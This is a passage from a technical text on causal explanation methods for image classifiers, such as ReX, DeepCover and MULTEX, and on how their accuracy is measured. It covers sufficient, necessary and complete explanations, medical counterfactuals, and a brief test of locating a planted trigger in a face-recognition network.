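Responsibility also handles redundancy better. In the earlier image with ten interchangeable patches, hiding half of the image at random left a difference in rates of only 0.002 for each relevant patch, whereas the definition of responsibility gives each of the ten a value of 1 and every background patch 0. The experimenter still has to test suitable variants to find these values. ReX routinely tests such variants, because one that shows only one of its four rectangles hides about three-quarters of the image.

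The drawback of this definition is that a single variant can determine a feature's score. Suppose the network follows the four-patch rule but also outputs "dog" when D is the only visible patch, perhaps because the wall and the masking colour form a shape resembling a dog. D is then sufficient by itself, so the definition gives it a responsibility of 1 and ranks it above A, B and C. Ochiai gives A 0.80 and the other three 0.53, so the odd result raises D only to the level of B and C. In an image with many more patches, it would hardly affect the counts.

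The rule in the algorithm's text is more resistant to this error. It gives D a score of 1/4, since the other three patches must be hidden before D matters. The 2021 formal definition is stricter still, because it requires that the label also stay the same when only some of those patches are hidden. Hiding A alone changes the label, so D is not a cause and scores 0.

Responsibility doesn't remove the redundancy problem in greedy extraction either. In the six-feature image from the previous chapter, the label requires B and C, or A with any one of D, E and F. Every explanation has two features, so all six have a responsibility of 1/2 by the definition. The extraction step may then reveal A, B and C in that order and report all three, as it did with the counts, even though B and C are enough. The greedy procedure therefore doesn't guarantee that every reported pixel is needed, although Chockler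 and colleagues wrote in 2021 that no pixel can be removed from their explanations without changing the label.

### Whether counts are causal too

Chockler and colleagues present ReX as a causal method, in contrast to tools that mask at random. But random masking is also an intervention, like assigning a drug by lottery in a trial, so the counts show more than correlation. When all masks are equally likely, the 0.75 difference in rates for A in the four-patch image is an average causal effect in the ordinary sense.

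DeepCover departs slightly from this ideal because its feedback rule raises every pixel's score. Comparing only variants with the same amount of masking would remove this distortion.

Counts therefore measure a feature's average effect over many masked variants, whereas responsibility depends on whether changing the feature would change the network's decision in some particular set of circumstances, and on how far those circumstances are from the starting image. The difference is similar to that between a drug trial, which estimates a drug's average effect, and an inquest, which seeks to establish what killed one person.

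Responsibility is more useful when effects cancel or when several features can substitute for one another, because averages then hide real dependence. When it is calculated exactly, a responsibility of 1/3 means that the smallest explanation containing the feature has three members. Counts are more useful when the experimenter wants to know how regularly a feature matters or distrusts individual results on strange masked images. Real photographs probably involve both situations, so it makes sense to calculate both scores from the same runs.

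### Whether pixels are causally independent

ReX's simple model requires that changing one pixel does not change another. Chockler and colleagues argue that this holds exactly for images. An image classifier receives data, not the scene behind it. Pixels in a photograph are strongly correlated because they record real objects, but the patch in a Photo Bombing picture leaves the rest of the photograph unchanged. They argue that a real object placed in front of the camera likewise leaves the pixels it does not cover unchanged.

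Chockler and colleagues warn that their independence assumption may give inaccurate results for concept bottleneck models and other models that claim to learn causes as well as correlations, but they do not explain how. A concept bottleneck model first predicts concepts that people can name, such as "has wings", and then uses them to choose a label. Masking a pixel does not change the other pixels, whichever network receives the image. The warning makes more sense if the explanation consists of concepts instead of pixels, because a change to "has wings" might also require a change to "can fly".

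Chockler and Halpern (2024), in *Explaining Image Classifiers*, show why independence is so helpful. Halpern's general definition of explanation requires a set of features to be sufficient and minimal, and also requires at least one of its features to belong to an actual cause of the outcome. They prove that the last requirement follows automatically if four conditions hold:

- The pixels are causally independent.
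- Every pattern of pixel values can occur.
- The output depends directly on nothing except the pixels.
- Some pattern of pixel values would change the label.

The experimenter then has to check only sufficiency and minimality.

Halpern's definition also covers a range of possible situations, whereas ReX tests only one. Chockler and Halpern suggest that the output of existing tools fits their definition if the possible situations are the original image and all its partly covered versions. An explanation must then preserve the label whichever other parts of the image are visible. For the four-patch image, AB and AC are still the explanations. Under the odd-number rule, A alone no longer qualifies, because showing B as well changes the label, and the only explanation is ABC. So the responsibility of 1 that ReX's definition gives to A, B and C here depends on judging them against a blank background.

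The 2026 paper refers readers to Chockler and Halpern for a fuller discussion of independence, but they are less confident about it. They write that there may well be causal connections between pixels and that no current approach seems to handle them. In their example, two pixels are connected so that turning the first on forces the second off, even when the second has power. The classifier outputs "active" if either pixel is on. Both have power, so the first is on and the second is off. If the first loses power, the second comes on and the label stays "active". A test that only removes the first pixel would therefore suggest that it made no difference, although it was the only pixel on. Under Halpern's definition it is a cause, because switching it off while holding the second pixel off, as it actually was, changes the label.

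Existing tools would also identify the first pixel, but only because they ignore the connection and mask each pixel separately. That is adequate for a user who wants to know how the network's output depends on the image file, but less so for one who wants to know what the output would have been if the scene had been different. For example, removing a dog from a garden would also remove its shadow, whereas masking the dog's pixels leaves the shadow on the grass.

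## Finding alternative, necessary and complete explanations

A minimal sufficient set is one part of an image that is enough for the network to assign its label. It does not show whether other parts would also be enough, whether the network would assign the same label without that set, or what accounts for the network's confidence. Later extensions of ReX address all three questions.

### Several explanations for one label

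DeepCover's greedy procedure stops at the first sufficient set it reaches. In the four-patch image, a tool that reports only AB leaves out AC, which is also sufficient.

In photographs, alternative explanations may lie far apart. Chockler and colleagues used ReX to score the responsibility of every pixel in a picture of a starfish, and the resulting map had four separate peaks. From these peaks they extracted four explanations, each enough on its own for the network to give the label "starfish". The map for a picture of a bison had only one peak.

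Greedy extraction is poorly suited to finding such alternatives because it takes the highest-ranked pixels wherever they lie. Chockler, Kelly and Kroening (2023), in *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers*, present a tool named MULTEX that searches the map one area at a time:

1. Place a circle at random on the image and mask everything outside it.
2. Run the network. If the original label does not return, enlarge the circle and try again, up to a fixed number of times.
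3. If the label is still missing, shrink the circle to its first size, move it towards an area of higher average responsibility, and go back to step 2.
4. Once the label returns, apply greedy extraction to the pixels inside the circle.
5. Repeat from other random positions.
6. Keep the largest group of explanations in which no two overlap by more than a chosen amount.

An image can have too many explanations, or minimal sufficient sets, to list them all. No minimal sufficient set contains another, so Sperner's theorem limits how many there can be. The limit is six for four features, but for a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels it is a number with about 15,000 digits. A classifier that tests whether at least half the pixels are green reaches the limit on an all-green image, because any half of the pixels is an explanation. MULTEX looks for ten explanations by default.

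The experiments counted only explanations that did not overlap at all. The published counts for about 3,900 ImageNet photographs give these shares with at least two:

| Network | Any confidence | At least 90% of the original confidence |
|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | 98% | 13% |
| ResNet-50 | 92% | 48% |
| Vision transformer | 31% | 5% |

Without the confidence condition, ResNet-50 had about 3.4 explanations per photograph. Multiple explanations are therefore normal for two of the three networks, but many of these explanations produce the label with much less confidence than the whole image does. ConvNeXt needs only a small area to produce a label, but a much larger one to produce it with high confidence.

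These counts probably miss some alternatives. AB and AC share patch A, so a search for separate explanations would report only one of them. The circle also favours compact explanations over ones made of several pieces, such as the two visible ends of a bus behind a pedestrian. MULTEX found a two-piece explanation for one such bus, but the paper describes that experiment as preliminary.

An additional explanation can reveal a mistake that the first one does not show. ResNet-50 labelled a photograph of a tennis player "tennis racket", and MULTEX found three explanations. Two contained part of the racket, but the third contained part of the player's shorts, and the network's confidence in it was slightly higher, at 0.25 against about 0.23 for the other two.

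In a 2020 aside about listing every explanation, Sun and colleagues remarked that multiple explanations do not necessarily give better insight into a decision, but they offered no experiment to support this. The MULTEX paper, co-written by two of them, Chockler and Kroening, argues that restricting the user to one explanation severely limits insight.

A user study in *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) supports the later view. Participants saw images that had several explanations and predicted how a network would respond when part of an image was hidden. Heatmaps from Grad-CAM and a similar tool did not help. Structured attention graphs, which display several explanations together, raised accuracy from 57% to 86%. However, these graphs also show what happens when one or two patches are removed from each explanation, which is close to the task, so the number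 of explanations may account for only part of the gain.

Sun and colleagues' caution still applies to long lists of weak explanations. The tool that makes structured attention graphs accepts any region that gives the original label a high enough probability, even if another label scores higher. When Chockler and colleagues lowered this probability threshold to 0.01 to compare the tool with MULTEX, the original label was the network's top label for only about 2% of the tool's explanations for ResNet-50 on ImageNet.

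### What is enough and what is needed

The shorts alone on a blank background are enough for the network to label the image "tennis racket", but it may not have needed them in the full photograph. Masking the shorts and leaving everything else visible tests this. A set of features is necessary if masking only that set changes the label, and minimal if no smaller part of it is necessary.

A set that is both sufficient and necessary is called complete, provided that no smaller part of it is both. Three simple rules show how the kinds differ:

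| The network outputs "dog" when it sees | Minimal sufficient sets | Minimal necessary sets | Complete sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, and at least one of B and C | AB, AC | A, BC | AB, AC |
| A or B | A, B | AB | AB |
| A and B | AB | A, B | AB |

Under the second rule, A is sufficient but not necessary, because B can replace it. Under the third, A is necessary but not sufficient.

In formal logic, if x is sufficient for y, then y is necessary for x. *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* (2021) points out that this does not hold for causes. Under the third rule, A is a necessary cause of the label, but the label does not cause A to be visible. The paper instead defines sufficiency and necessity as separate probabilities. Sufficiency is the probability that introducing the cause would produce the effect when both are absent, and necessity is the probability that removing the cause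 would prevent the effect when both are present. For images, the test of sufficiency therefore starts from a blank picture and the test of necessity from the full one.

If revealing more of an image never makes a classifier lose the label, every necessary set must share a feature with every sufficient set. Otherwise, masking the necessary set would leave a sufficient set fully visible, and the classifier would keep the label. Kelly and Chockler (2025) prove this in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, and also show that real classifiers do not always meet this condition. When they started with a sufficient set for a photograph of a ladybug and revealed a few more pixels (the paper gives both 10 and 20), ResNet-50 changed its label to "eft", a young newt.

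Without that condition, a sufficient set and a necessary set can have no patches in common. Under the earlier odd-number rule, A alone is sufficient, and B alone is necessary because masking it leaves an even number of the three relevant patches visible.

*Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (Bharti, Yi and Sulam, 2024) defined both sufficient and necessary sets for explanations before Kelly and Chockler did. It treats sufficiency and necessity as matters of degree and searches for one set that balances them, using a weight α to control the balance. If the weighted error is at most ε, the set is within ε/α of being sufficient and ε/(1 − α) of being necessary. With equal weights and an ε of 0.05, neither error exceeds 0.1.

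### Complete explanations and the network's confidence

Some features that seem redundant are needed for a complete explanation. In the earlier six-feature image, greedy extraction reports ABC, although B and C are enough to produce the label. Masking only B and C leaves A visible with D, E and F, so the label stays the same. ABC is a complete explanation, and removing A would make it less informative about what the label depends on.

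Kelly and Chockler also take account of confidence. ResNet-50 labelled one photograph "washbasin" with a confidence of 0.6, but gave the sufficient set the same label with a confidence of only 0.04. Even 0.04 can be the highest score because the network chooses among a thousand labels. Such a set explains the label but little of the original confidence.

They therefore allow the user to require at least a fraction δ of the original confidence. A stricter version, the 1-complete explanation, must match that confidence exactly. The method uses ReX's ranking of the pixels:

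1. Reveal the highest-ranked pixels on a blank background, and mask the same pixels in a copy of the full image.
2. Add pixels in ranked order until the first picture has the original label with enough confidence and the second has lost it. These pixels form the complete explanation.
3. To match the original confidence, add low-ranked pixels if the confidence is too high, or high-ranked ones if it is too low. Stop when the two values agree to four decimal places.

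The pixels added in step 3 are called adjustment pixels. For the washbasin, the model's confidence in the complete explanation was 0.757, higher than for the whole photograph. Adding the adjustment pixels lowered it to 0.6, by which point the explanation covered 82% of the image. The model still labelled the adjustment pixels "washbasin" when it saw only them, so the same pixels can support a label by themselves and reduce confidence in it when combined with others.

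The label a network gives after a complete explanation is masked can also be informative. Masking the washbasin's explanation changed the label to "toilet seat". In a photograph of a colobus monkey, masking the explanation changed the label to "guenon", another monkey, so the masked pixels distinguished the species. Those pixels seem to centre on the muzzle. The new label was usually, but not always, close to the original in ImageNet's category hierarchy. In one exception, MobileNet misclassified a scene as an ox, and masking the explanation changed the label to "moped".

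Kelly and Chockler tested three networks on three collections of photographs, including about 4,000 from ImageNet. On average, ReX's sufficient sets covered about 4% of the image and LIME's about 14%. Grad-CAM's covered about 5% for ResNet-50 but 61% for Swin-T, a type of transformer. Matching the original confidence took far more pixels with every ranking, with averages of 53% of the image for ReX, 54% for LIME and 59% for Grad-CAM.

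Adding a pixel can move the confidence past its target without matching it to four decimal places, and the procedure then keeps adding pixels. These larger figures therefore do not show that half of each photograph mattered to the decision. A looser tolerance would probably give smaller sets.

Computing all of these explanations took about 6 seconds per image for ResNet-50 and MobileNet, and about 16 seconds for Swin-T. The results are approximate because the extraction is greedy. A reimplementation should record the sufficient set as soon as the label first returns, because the published pseudocode saves both sets at the end of step 2, which would make them identical.

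### The link to logic-based explanations

Logic-based methods treat the classifier as an explicit formula and prove properties of it. An abductive explanation is a minimal version of the robust sufficient set described earlier, so fixing its features keeps the label whatever values the other features take. A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of features that can change the label when their values change and the others stay fixed.

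Kelly and Chockler prove that causal explanations are equivalent to abductive ones, but only if the causal explanation must preserve the label in every possible context, not just on one blank background. For a photograph, these contexts include a different animal filling the rest of the frame, and few small sets of pixels would preserve the label in all of them.

The explanations that have the formal properties of logic-based ones are different from those that are practical for image classifiers, though the paper presents causal explanations as having both advantages. Logic-based methods usually need strong assumptions about the model, such as that raising a feature's value never lowers the predicted class. ReX avoids these assumptions by testing relatively few masked images, so its results lack the abductive guarantee.

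Two of the paper's other formal claims need correction or qualification. The first is that every explanation valid across many contexts is contained in one that is valid on a blank background. The odd-number rule is a counterexample, since only ABC works across all partial maskings but A is enough on a blank background. The reverse inclusion holds, because a set that works in every context must contain one that works on a blank background.

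The other claim equates contrastive explanations with sufficient ones. For the full four-patch image, the sets that can change the label are the necessary sets, A and BC, whereas the sufficient sets are AB and AC. The claim holds if the user instead starts from the blank image and asks which patches would have to appear for the network to output "dog".

### Building counterfactual medical images

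Masking is less helpful when a network classifies an image as "no tumour", because there is no detected tumour to hide. A doctor may instead want to know what change to the image would make the output "tumour". The changed image is called a counterfactual. Most methods train a generative model to produce it, so the result may depend on what the generator has learned as well as on the classifier.

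Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, avoid a generator by using explanations of other images:

1. Run ReX in advance on reference images that the classifier labels positive, and store an explanation for each.
2. For a new negative image, find the most similar positive one.
3. List the distinct pixel values in that image's explanation.
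4. Place a small rectangle on the negative image, either where the explanation lies in the positive image or where a clinician chooses.
5. Move the pixel values inside the rectangle a step closer to the nearest values on the list, and run the classifier.
6. Repeat step 5 until the label changes. If the image first becomes too different from the original, start again with a larger rectangle.

An optional last step smooths the edges of the altered area. The pseudocode does not test the image again after smoothing, so a user should check that the smoothed image still gets the new label.

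The experiments used 560 slices from brain scans and 277 photographs of skin lesions. Existing classifiers had labelled all of these images negative, correctly or incorrectly. An attempt succeeded if it changed the label and kept the image within a chosen distance of the original. One of the distance measures was LPIPS, which uses a neural network to estimate how different two images look to people. With complete explanations, the method succeeded on 85% of the brain images within an LPIPS distance of 0.25 and on 67% of the skin images within 0.48.

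At small distances, this version outperformed the two generative methods, the version with sufficient explanations, and simply pasting an explanation onto the new image. When larger changes were allowed, both generative methods and the pasting of complete explanations outperformed it on skin images, often by altering much of the picture. Pasting sometimes replaced the whole lesion. One of the generators, a generative adversarial network, produced unusually similar outputs, which suggests it had learned a standard change to apply to every patient.

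The success measure favours this method, which looks for small changes, over generators trained to produce realistic pictures. It is also unclear how much the causal explanations contribute. The method copies pixel values but not their arrangement, so the altered rectangle may not resemble the evidence in the reference image. A comparison with values from a random part of the positive image would help show how much the explanations matter, but the paper does not include one.

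Kelly and colleagues present their counterfactuals as a way to audit the classifier, not as pictures of how a disease would develop. If a slight, medically meaningless change in brightness switches the classification from "healthy" to "tumour", the auditor has found a weakness. No one has yet tested whether clinicians find these images useful.

### Questions and costs

The first five rows below use the same ranking of an image's pixels, which takes about 2,000 network runs to compute under the simple assumptions in the previous chapter. A step means revealing or masking the next pixel or group of pixels in the ranking.

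| Question | Explanation | Further network runs |
|---|---|---|
| What is enough for this label? | Sufficient set | One per step |
| What else would be enough? | Further sufficient sets | Up to positions × sizes for each circle, then one per extraction step |
| What could be masked to remove the label? | Necessary set | One per step |
| What is both enough and needed? | Complete explanation | Two per step |
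| Why this confidence? | Complete explanation with adjustment pixels | Two per step, then one per adjustment step |
| What change would give another label? | Counterfactual image | Up to rectangle sizes × pixel values |

If each step reveals one pixel, finding a sufficient set of the average size in Kelly and Chockler's experiments takes about 2,200 runs, and finding an explanation that covers 53% of the image takes at least 26,600. Revealing 1% of the image at each step would reduce these figures to about 5 and at least 53, but the confidence would then seldom match to four decimal places.

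With ten rectangle sizes and 200 pixel values, the search for a counterfactual takes at most 2,000 runs. Ranking the pixels of 1,000 positive reference images beforehand would take about two million runs, but the experimenter does this only once for each classifier.

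## Measuring whether the explanations are accurate

Nobody knows in advance which pixels a network relied on to label a photograph, so researchers have to test explanations indirectly. They measure how few pixels an explanation needs, how the network's output changes as they reveal or mask the top-ranked pixels, and how well those pixels match an object that someone has outlined in the picture or added to it. Each measure relies on an assumption about what a correct explanation looks like, and these assumptions sometimes conflict.

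### DeepCover on ordinary photographs

In 2020 Sun and colleagues ran DeepCover on 1,000 random ImageNet photographs with the classifier VGG16. They mainly measured size, the share of pixels that greedy extraction reveals before VGG16 gives the original label again. Nearly 40% of the photographs needed no more than a tenth of their pixels, which they describe as twice as good as Extremal, the best of the five competing tools.

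Sun and colleagues also masked the full photograph, starting with the highest-ranked pixels, until the label changed. With DeepCover's ranking, masking at most 2% of the pixels changed the label for 60% of the photographs. Extremal needed 4% to reach the same share. This result is more persuasive than the one for size because DeepCover does not build its explanations this way. However, 2% of the image is about 1,000 pixels, and Sun and colleagues do not report how many randomly chosen pixels they would have had to mask to change the label.

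A further check ran DeepCover on a network that was still in training, and the explanations changed as the network's coefficients changed. This is a minimum requirement for any tool, because an explanation that stayed the same throughout would describe the picture rather than the network. Meeting the requirement does not show that the explanations are accurate.

### Planted pandas and planted triggers

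The Roaming Panda collection was an attempt to create images with a known answer. Sun and colleagues pasted part of a red panda onto 1,000 other images and checked that both VGG16 and MobileNet labelled the results "red panda". They reasoned that the explanation must lie within the pasted pixels. The table gives the share of images on which the overlap between a tool's top-ranked pixels and the pasted area (shared area divided by combined area) reached three thresholds:

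| Overlap | DeepCover | RISE | Extremal | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 0.5 | 76.7% | 55.8% | 70.7% | 0% |
| At least 0.6 | 54.9% | 42.9% | 21.5% | 0% |
| At least 0.7 | 9.8% | 25.7% | 2.2% | 0% |

DeepCover found the panda most often, but RISE closely matched the panda's outline more than twice as often as DeepCover did. The best tool therefore depends on the threshold for counting a match.

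The results also depend on how many top-ranked pixels are compared with the panda. Sun and colleagues say only that this cut-off ranges from 1% to 100% of the image. If the panda covers 20% of the image, the overlap cannot exceed 0.5 with a cut-off of either 10% or 40%, however good the ranking is. If Sun and colleagues tried every cut-off and kept the best, the table shows the overlap each ranking could achieve for someone who already knew the panda's size. If they used one cut-off throughout, a different one might have changed the order of the tools.

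The overlap measure also fits poorly with DeepCover's definition of an explanation. A minimal sufficient set might contain only the panda's face. If the face covers 4% of the picture and the whole panda covers 20%, a perfect explanation has an overlap of 0.2 and counts as a failure.

Sun and colleagues take the results, including Grad-CAM's 0%, as support for the benchmark, but a score of exactly zero on 1,000 images is more likely due to a fault in the comparison, such as an unsuitable cut-off or a mistake in running the tool. Grad-CAM's coarse map would explain blurred outlines but hardly a failure on every image. In the 2026 experiments described below, about two-thirds of the pixels in Grad-CAM's explanations lay inside the outlined object for two of three networks. The 0% is therefore weak evidence against Grad-CAM and a reason for some caution about the other figures in the table.

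The test with planted triggers has a better-established correct answer, because it used a face-recognition network deliberately trained to give a chosen output whenever a small square appeared in the lower right corner of the image. The top 8% of pixels in DeepCover's ranking had an average overlap of 0.6 with the square, and the overlap was at least 0.5 for 80% of the triggers. If the square also covers about 8% of the image, an overlap of 0.6 means that these pixels cover three-quarters of the square, since 0.75/(2 − 0.75) = 0.6.

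Sun and colleagues do not explain why they chose the 8% cut-off, and a user looking for an unknown trigger would not know its size. The choice of cut-off matters less here than for the pandas, because a person would probably become suspicious at almost any cut-off after seeing the same corner highlighted in many pictures. The test included no competing tools, so it shows that DeepCover can find a trigger but not that it does so better than RISE or LIME.

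### ReX's smaller explanations

In their 2026 paper, Chockler and colleagues compared ReX with eight other tools on three networks and four collections of photographs. They applied ReX's greedy extraction to every tool's ranking. ReX had the smallest average explanation in all twelve combinations of network and collection. On ImageNet, the averages as a share of the image were:

| Tool | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer | ConvNeXt |
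|---|---|---|---|
| ReX | 3.3% | 16.9% | 2.9% |
| Grad-CAM | 4.9% | 62.8% | 3.4% |
| LIME | 6.5% | 22.5% | 4.9% |
| RISE | 10.3% | 33.6% | 6.2% |

ReX was also reasonably fast. It took about 4 seconds to rank the pixels, as did LIME. RISE took about 10 seconds, and the gradient-based tools other than Grad-CAM took about 3.

DeepCover does not appear in these tables, although the paper mentions it as related work. DeepCover's 2020 results came from a different network, so they are not directly comparable. The closest comparison is with ReX's forerunner CET, which beat DeepCover on partly hidden objects but not on the pandas. It is therefore unknown whether ReX's ranking is better than DeepCover's counts on ordinary photographs.

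Size is a natural measure for ReX because ReX looks for small sets of pixels that are enough, on a blank background, to restore the network's label. Using the same extraction step for every tool makes the comparison consistent, but it also judges every tool by ReX's goal. A Shapley value, for example, divides credit among features over many combinations and is not designed to pick out the smallest set that restores a label. The table is good evidence that ReX finds small sufficient sets, but much weaker evidence that its ranking describes the network more accurately than the other tools do.

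The masking value also affects explanation size. *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong* (2025) points out that ReX guarantees an explanation is sufficient only for the masking value used, which is zero by default. In the earlier experiments by Chanchal and colleagues, replacing zero with the maximum value changed the average size for ResNet-50 by more than ReX's lead over Grad-CAM on that network.

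A very small explanation can be a warning sign. The "ibex" sets that contained no part of the animal were small and sufficient, but the mask may have contributed to their label. A method that searches harder for small sets will probably find more like these. Size also varies with the network. ReX's explanations were five times as large for the vision transformer as for ResNet-50, but this does not mean ReX was five times less accurate on the transformer. Size is most useful for comparing rankings on the same network, images and masking value, and only if the user wants a minimal sufficient set.

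### Insertion and deletion curves

Insertion and deletion curves, introduced with RISE, test the whole pixel ranking. For insertion, the experimenter starts with a blank image, reveals pixels from the top of the ranking down, and plots the network's confidence in the original label. A large area under the curve means confidence rose early. For deletion, the experimenter starts with the full image and masks pixels in the same order, so a small area is better. Chockler and colleagues divide both areas by the network's confidence for the full image. The insertion score can then exceed 1, because some partly masked images produce higher confidence than the full one.

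The four-patch image shows how the two scores behave. Suppose the network's confidence in "dog" is 1 when its rule holds and 0 otherwise:

| Rule for "dog" | Ranking | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, and at least one of B and C | A, B, C, D | 0.625 | 0.125 |
| A or B | A, B, C, D | 0.875 | 0.375 |
| A or B | A, C, D, B | 0.875 | 0.875 |

These are some of the average scores on ImageNet. GradientSHAP and KernelSHAP both estimate Shapley values, GradientSHAP from gradients and KernelSHAP by a method like LIME's.

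| Tool | ResNet-50, insertion | ResNet-50, deletion | Transformer, insertion | Transformer, deletion | ConvNeXt, insertion | ConvNeXt, deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReX | 1.11 | 0.34 | 0.69 | 0.20 | 0.88 | 0.35 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.01 | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.86 | 0.44 |
| LIME | 0.99 | 0.33 | 0.73 | 0.17 | 0.82 | 0.47 |
| RISE | 0.89 | 0.37 | 0.60 | 0.17 | 0.81 | 0.51 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.56 | 0.09 | 0.71 | 0.17 |
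| KernelSHAP | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.41 |

ReX had the best insertion score for two of the three networks, except that it came slightly behind LIME and Grad-CAM for ConvNeXt on the Photo Bombing images. For the third network, the vision transformer, LIME beat ReX in all four collections. Chockler and colleagues' statement that ReX outperforms the other tools on insertion is therefore too broad.

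Chockler and colleagues reject deletion as a measure of quality. They argue that a low deletion score is achievable only if the image has one explanation or the tool reports only one. ReX's map of the starfish, which has four separate explanations, scored 0.97 for insertion. Its deletion score was 0.32, because the model keeps the label until masking has damaged all four. The bison's map, with a single peak, had a deletion score of 0.1. On an image like the starfish, they argue, a tool can keep the score low only by discarding information about the other explanations, so that masking becomes almost random once the first is gone. They conclude that the deletion score reflects the model and the image more than the explanation.

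The four-patch example supports part of this argument. If either A or B is enough, no ranking can have a deletion score below 0.375, so even a perfect ranking can have a fairly high one. But that limit applies to every tool that explains the same image, so a comparison between tools can still be fair. The last row of the first table counts against the claim that a tool does better by discarding alternatives. A ranking that puts B last has missed the second explanation, and its deletion score rises to 0.875 while its insertion score stays the same. This failure, which shows up in the deletion score but not the insertion score, should matter to researchers who value ReX's ability to find several explanations.

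Chockler and colleagues' own results do not fit the argument well either. In the earlier experiments with MULTEX, photographs with several separate explanations were far more common for ConvNeXt than for a vision transformer. If multiple explanations raised ReX's deletion scores, ReX should have compared worst with other tools on ConvNeXt. Instead, in all four collections, it beat both LIME and RISE on ConvNeXt and lost to both on the transformer. Kelly and colleagues also report that multiple explanations do not occur in their brain and skin images, so the objection would not apply to such images.

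The KernelSHAP scores suggest a better reason to distrust deletion. If an experimenter reveals or masks pixels in random order, the two areas should be equal on average, because a picture with a random 30% of its pixels visible is the same whether the experimenter revealed that 30% or masked the other 70%. KernelSHAP's areas are almost equal for all three networks, so its ranking was probably close to random, perhaps because the default settings were unsuitable. Yet its deletion score of 0.26 on ResNet-50 is better than those of ReX, LIME, RISE and Grad-CAM, which means that masking pixels almost at random reduced confidence faster than masking the pixels those tools ranked highest.

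The likely explanation is that random masking speckles the whole picture, and ResNet-50 performs poorly on speckled images. Rankings based on gradients tend to be scattered too, which could explain why GradientSHAP has the best deletion scores but mediocre insertion scores. *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021) reports a similar pattern with other tools. On ImageNet, RISE had the best insertion score, at 0.50, against 0.28 for ε-LRP and DeepLIFT, two methods that trace the output back through the network's layers. Those two had the best deletion scores, at 0.014 against 0.044 for RISE.

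Deletion could still be useful with a control. An experimenter could mask whole patches in ranked order, then mask patches of the same size in random places, and compare the results to see how much of the drop comes from the ranking. The same control would make DeepCover's 2% result easier to interpret. Without deletion, the remaining measures are size and insertion, which both start from a blank image and test only whether pixels are sufficient, not whether the network needed them in the original photograph.

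### Overlap with the object

Two of the collections, ECSSD and PASCAL VOC, come with outlines drawn by people. Chockler and colleagues measured what share of each explanation fell inside them. On ECSSD, ReX came behind at least one competitor for every network:

| Tool | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer | ConvNeXt |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReX | 62% | 53% | 57% |
| LIME | 65% | 55% | 58% |
| Grad-CAM | 67% | 25% | 68% |

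The paper's text gives the transformer figures for LIME and ReX as 0.73 and 0.72, but these appear to be their insertion scores. Chockler and colleagues reasonably point out that ReX's explanations are smaller, so fewer pixels fall outside the object in absolute terms. Multiplying the averages for ResNet-50 puts these pixels at roughly 1.6% of the image for ReX and 2.8% for Grad-CAM.

On PASCAL VOC, ReX seems far ahead. For ResNet-50, 64% of its explanation falls inside the object's outline, against 32% for Grad-CAM and 30% for LIME. But ReX's share is about the same as on ECSSD, while the shares for Grad-CAM and LIME are less than half what they were there. Smaller objects or tighter outlines in PASCAL VOC should have lowered ReX's share too. The paper does not explain the difference, and it would be unwise to rely on the result until someone reproduces it.

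The Photo Bombing images, which in this version have black patches, give a clearer result. Chockler and colleagues placed the patches so that the label stayed the same, so it is fair to expect an explanation to avoid them. For ResNet-50, 97% of the average ReX explanation lay outside the patch, compared with 89% for LIME, 88% for RISE and 85% for Grad-CAM. The nearly random KernelSHAP ranking scored 92%, which suggests that the patches cover about 8% of the image and that a tool could reach 92% by chance. Of the other four tools, only ReX did better than that.

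Outlines of the object are a weaker standard because they assume that the network uses the object. A program that ignored the network and traced the main object in each picture would get a perfect score. If a network recognises boats by the water around them, an accurate explanation should score badly. In *Out-of-the-box*, Navaratnarajah, Kelly and Chockler (2025) studied object detectors, which are networks that draw a box around each object they find. They altered the detectors' outputs by changing only pixels that ReX had identified, some of them outside the box. In their preliminary analysis, about 62% of ReX's pixel sets were not fully inside the detector's box. Some of the pixels that an overlap measure counts as errors may therefore be ones the network uses.

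### Brain scans

The same problem arises in medicine. *MRxaI* (Blake, Chockler and colleagues, 2023) tested five tools on a ResNet-50 network that classifies slices of brain scans as showing a tumour or not. The scans came from 110 patients, and a radiologist had outlined the tumours. The study excluded tumours that the network missed, which left about 1,250 slices to explain. Every tool ran with its default settings, except for a budget of 2,000 masked variants where this applied.

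| Tool | Dice score | Penalised Dice score | Separate areas per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReX | 0.42 | 0.55 | 1.5 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.33 | 0.41 | 9.1 |
| SHAP | 0.27 | 0.33 | 12.0 |
| LIME | 0.16 | 0.28 | 2.4 |
| RISE | 0.10 | 0.33 | 2.6 |

The Dice score, used earlier to compare masking values, measures shared pixels. Blake and colleagues designed the penalised version because the ordinary score is 0 for any explanation that misses the tumour, whether by a little or a lot. The penalised version averages three numbers: the Dice score, the smaller area divided by the larger, and a term that falls from 1 to 0 as the centres of the two areas move apart.

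This makes the penalised score very lenient. An explanation that is the same size as the tumour but misses it completely, with its centre a quarter of the maximum distance away, scores (0 + 1 + 0.75)/3, or 0.58. That is higher than ReX's average. Blake and colleagues acknowledge that clinicians still need to validate the measure. ReX leads on both this score and the ordinary Dice score, but the ordinary score is easier to trust for now.

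The other tools failed for different reasons. RISE's masks covered only about a tenth of the image, so 77% of its variants kept the label. DeepCover, which was not part of the comparison, has a feedback rule designed to prevent this imbalance between variants that keep the label and variants that change it. By chance, RISE's masks also almost never covered the front of the head, an area its explanations often highlighted. LIME divided each scan into about 40 segments, which were generally larger than the relevant anatomy. SHAP returned an empty map for some scans because none of its variants changed the label.

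These problems come partly from the default settings, which the developers of the other tools did not choose with brain scans in mind. Blake and colleagues accept that tuning could probably improve every tool, but argue that defaults give the simplest comparison, since a clinician would not know which values to choose. This is a fair test of how the tools perform without tuning, but it does not establish which method is best when each is properly tuned.

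ReX also had faults. Some of its explanations had straight edges that cut through the tumour, because ReX searched for them inside a square box and stopped as soon as the box contained enough of the tumour to produce the label.

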